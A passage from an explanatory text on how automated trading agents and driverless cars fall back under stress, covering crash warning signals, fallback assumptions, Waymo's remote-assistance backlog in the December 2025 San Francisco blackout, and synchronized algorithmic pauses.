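A signal appeared in the price before five of the seven crashes, but not before the two that followed sudden tariff news. Garcia Seuma suggests that slow-building crashes are preceded by a warning in the price and sudden shocks are not. This is plausible, because the market's earlier movements need not reflect an announcement that nobody expects. But the idea came from these same seven crashes, so it needs to be tested on new ones. Rising variance did not help distinguish the two kinds of crash, since it appeared in most variables before both.

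Before all six crashes with data, the buyer–seller ratio varied less and less, which Garcia Seuma interprets as a sign that trading had become persistently one-sided. Based on a comparison with 300 ordinary periods, this pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence, but two of the six crashes looked much like ordinary periods.

This would make a poor alarm. A cut-off that flags 5% of ordinary periods would have caught four of the six crashes. If a monitor applied it once a day and a crash came every 180 days, it would give about nine false alarms between crashes, or 13 to 14 for each crash it caught. The test also used the known start of each crash to choose the period before it, which a live monitor could not do. An agent could still respond to such a signal with a small precaution, such as borrowing slightly less.

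### What fallbacks take for granted

Once an alarm sounds, the agent can stop, reduce its positions, hand control to a simpler program or ask a person. Each response can fail for reasons that developers may overlook as easily as they overlooked the original assumption.

| Fallback | What it assumes | What could make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stop acting | Doing nothing is safe | The agent holds positions that keep losing value |
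| Reduce positions | Somebody will buy at an acceptable price | Buyers have left, or other agents are selling too |
| Use a simpler program | The simpler program does not rely on what has failed | Both read the same faulty feed |
| Ask a person | Someone is free and can respond in time | Many agents ask at once |

If the token lender's feed freezes, it makes sense to stop lending. But if the lender also stops selling deposits, a deposit worth $75 could fall by 30% to $52.50 during the pause and no longer cover its $60 loan. The developer has to decide separately for each action whether the agent should continue it during a freeze.

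Traders often reduce a position with a stop-loss order, which sells automatically once the price reaches a chosen level. Suppose a trader bought €100,000 at 1.20 francs per euro and placed a stop at 1.19, expecting to lose at most 1,000 francs. On the morning the Swiss floor ended, 1.02 was among the prices brokers showed. If that was the next available price, the trader lost 18,000 francs. A limit on the selling price would have prevented the sale at 1.02 but left the trader holding the euros.

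Halving a position limits the cost of a wrong decision. In August 2007, a fund with 8:1 leverage that halved its positions when the alarm sounded would have fallen to $79.73 on Thursday and recovered to $89.16 on Friday, assuming it could trade at Wednesday's closing prices. It would have given up part of the rebound for a better chance of keeping its credit until Friday.

Switching to a simpler program works best if developers have tested it under the conditions that trigger the switch. The oil exchange had tested its alternative option formula before needing it. But a simple rule for selling deposits is no safer than a complicated one if both use the frozen price.

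### Asking for help in a blackout

An agent can hand over to a human, who can recognise a situation that no developer foresaw, but how safe this is depends on how many agents need help at the same time. This became clear in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of the city.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, programs its cars to treat an unlit traffic signal as a four-way stop, but a car may also ask a remote worker to confirm that it can go (*Autonomously navigating the real world*, 2025). The company introduced these requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they worked in smaller power cuts. During a larger power cut one Saturday, its cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit signals but sent so many requests that a backlog formed.

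Waymo (2026) later gave California's regulator a timeline. Signals began to fail around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal. Some cars waited at junctions for an answer and added to the congestion, and at about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Not all of these stops involved unlit signals, and the cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of them.

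*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also represents the city's fire, police and emergency departments, reports that a stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. The hotline was a second fallback for when the first failed, but it also needed staff who were free to answer. The city acknowledges that it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

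Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose 20 workers can each answer one request a minute, and cars normally send 10 a minute, leaving half of the workers' time spare. If a power cut raises the number of requests to 30 a minute, the queue grows by 10 every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request will take 15 minutes to reach a worker. Waymo had 70 remote workers for about 3,000 cars across the country in March 2026, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), though the company said it could add workers when demand rose.

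Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that this appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. A test of one car at one unlit signal could have gone perfectly without exposing the hidden assumption that few cars would need help at once. Stanford CIS adds that some of the cars were blocking one another, so workers who treated each car separately might not have been able to clear the jam.

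Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about unlit signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there ask less often. The alert monitors the fallback itself. It could have been useful between noon and 5 p.m., when the signals were already failing but the queue had not yet formed.

### When everyone pauses

When Waymo withdrew its cars, it had them pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves to avoid adding to the traffic. It could stagger the withdrawal because it controlled the whole fleet, but nobody coordinates withdrawals among competing trading firms.

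In the Flash Crash of 2010, many firms' programs paused together and left some shares with almost no buyers, although each firm had a good reason to stop. Firms could try to avoid this by setting their programs to pause at different price falls. If one of ten firms pauses after a fall of 3%, another after 4%, and so on up to 12%, half of them will still be buying at a fall of 7%.

However, as the price fell further, sellers would offer the same $10 million to fewer and fewer firms, and the firm with the highest limit would be the last one buying. Every firm would therefore prefer a low limit for itself, and the firms would again pause together.

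The same incentive makes it hard to stagger sales. The ten funds with $1 billion of the same shares would need seven days to sell to buyers who take $150 million a day, and each would want to sell on the first day. Khandani and Lo mention a practice that could help, sunshine trading, in which a fund announces a large sale in advance. Buyers then know that the fund needs cash and has no secret bad news about the shares, so they may offer a better price. But competitors also learn what the fund must sell, which is dangerous if they can sell ahead of it.

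A pause that the exchange imposes on everyone, like the five-second one in 2010, avoids part of the problem because it stops the sellers too. But it needs to cover connected markets. If an exchange stops trading in a token while other exchanges continue, an agent that hedges on the paused exchange can't adjust its hedge as the price moves elsewhere. Traders who see a pause approaching may also rush to sell before it begins.

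A developer can't pause the whole market, but can avoid giving an agent the same fallback as everyone else's. Breedon and colleagues suggest that trading algorithms may come to behave less alike under stress as their developers gain experience of stressed markets. But the algorithms could also become more alike if many developers train their agents on the same few market breaks and the agents learn to stop buying at the same point.
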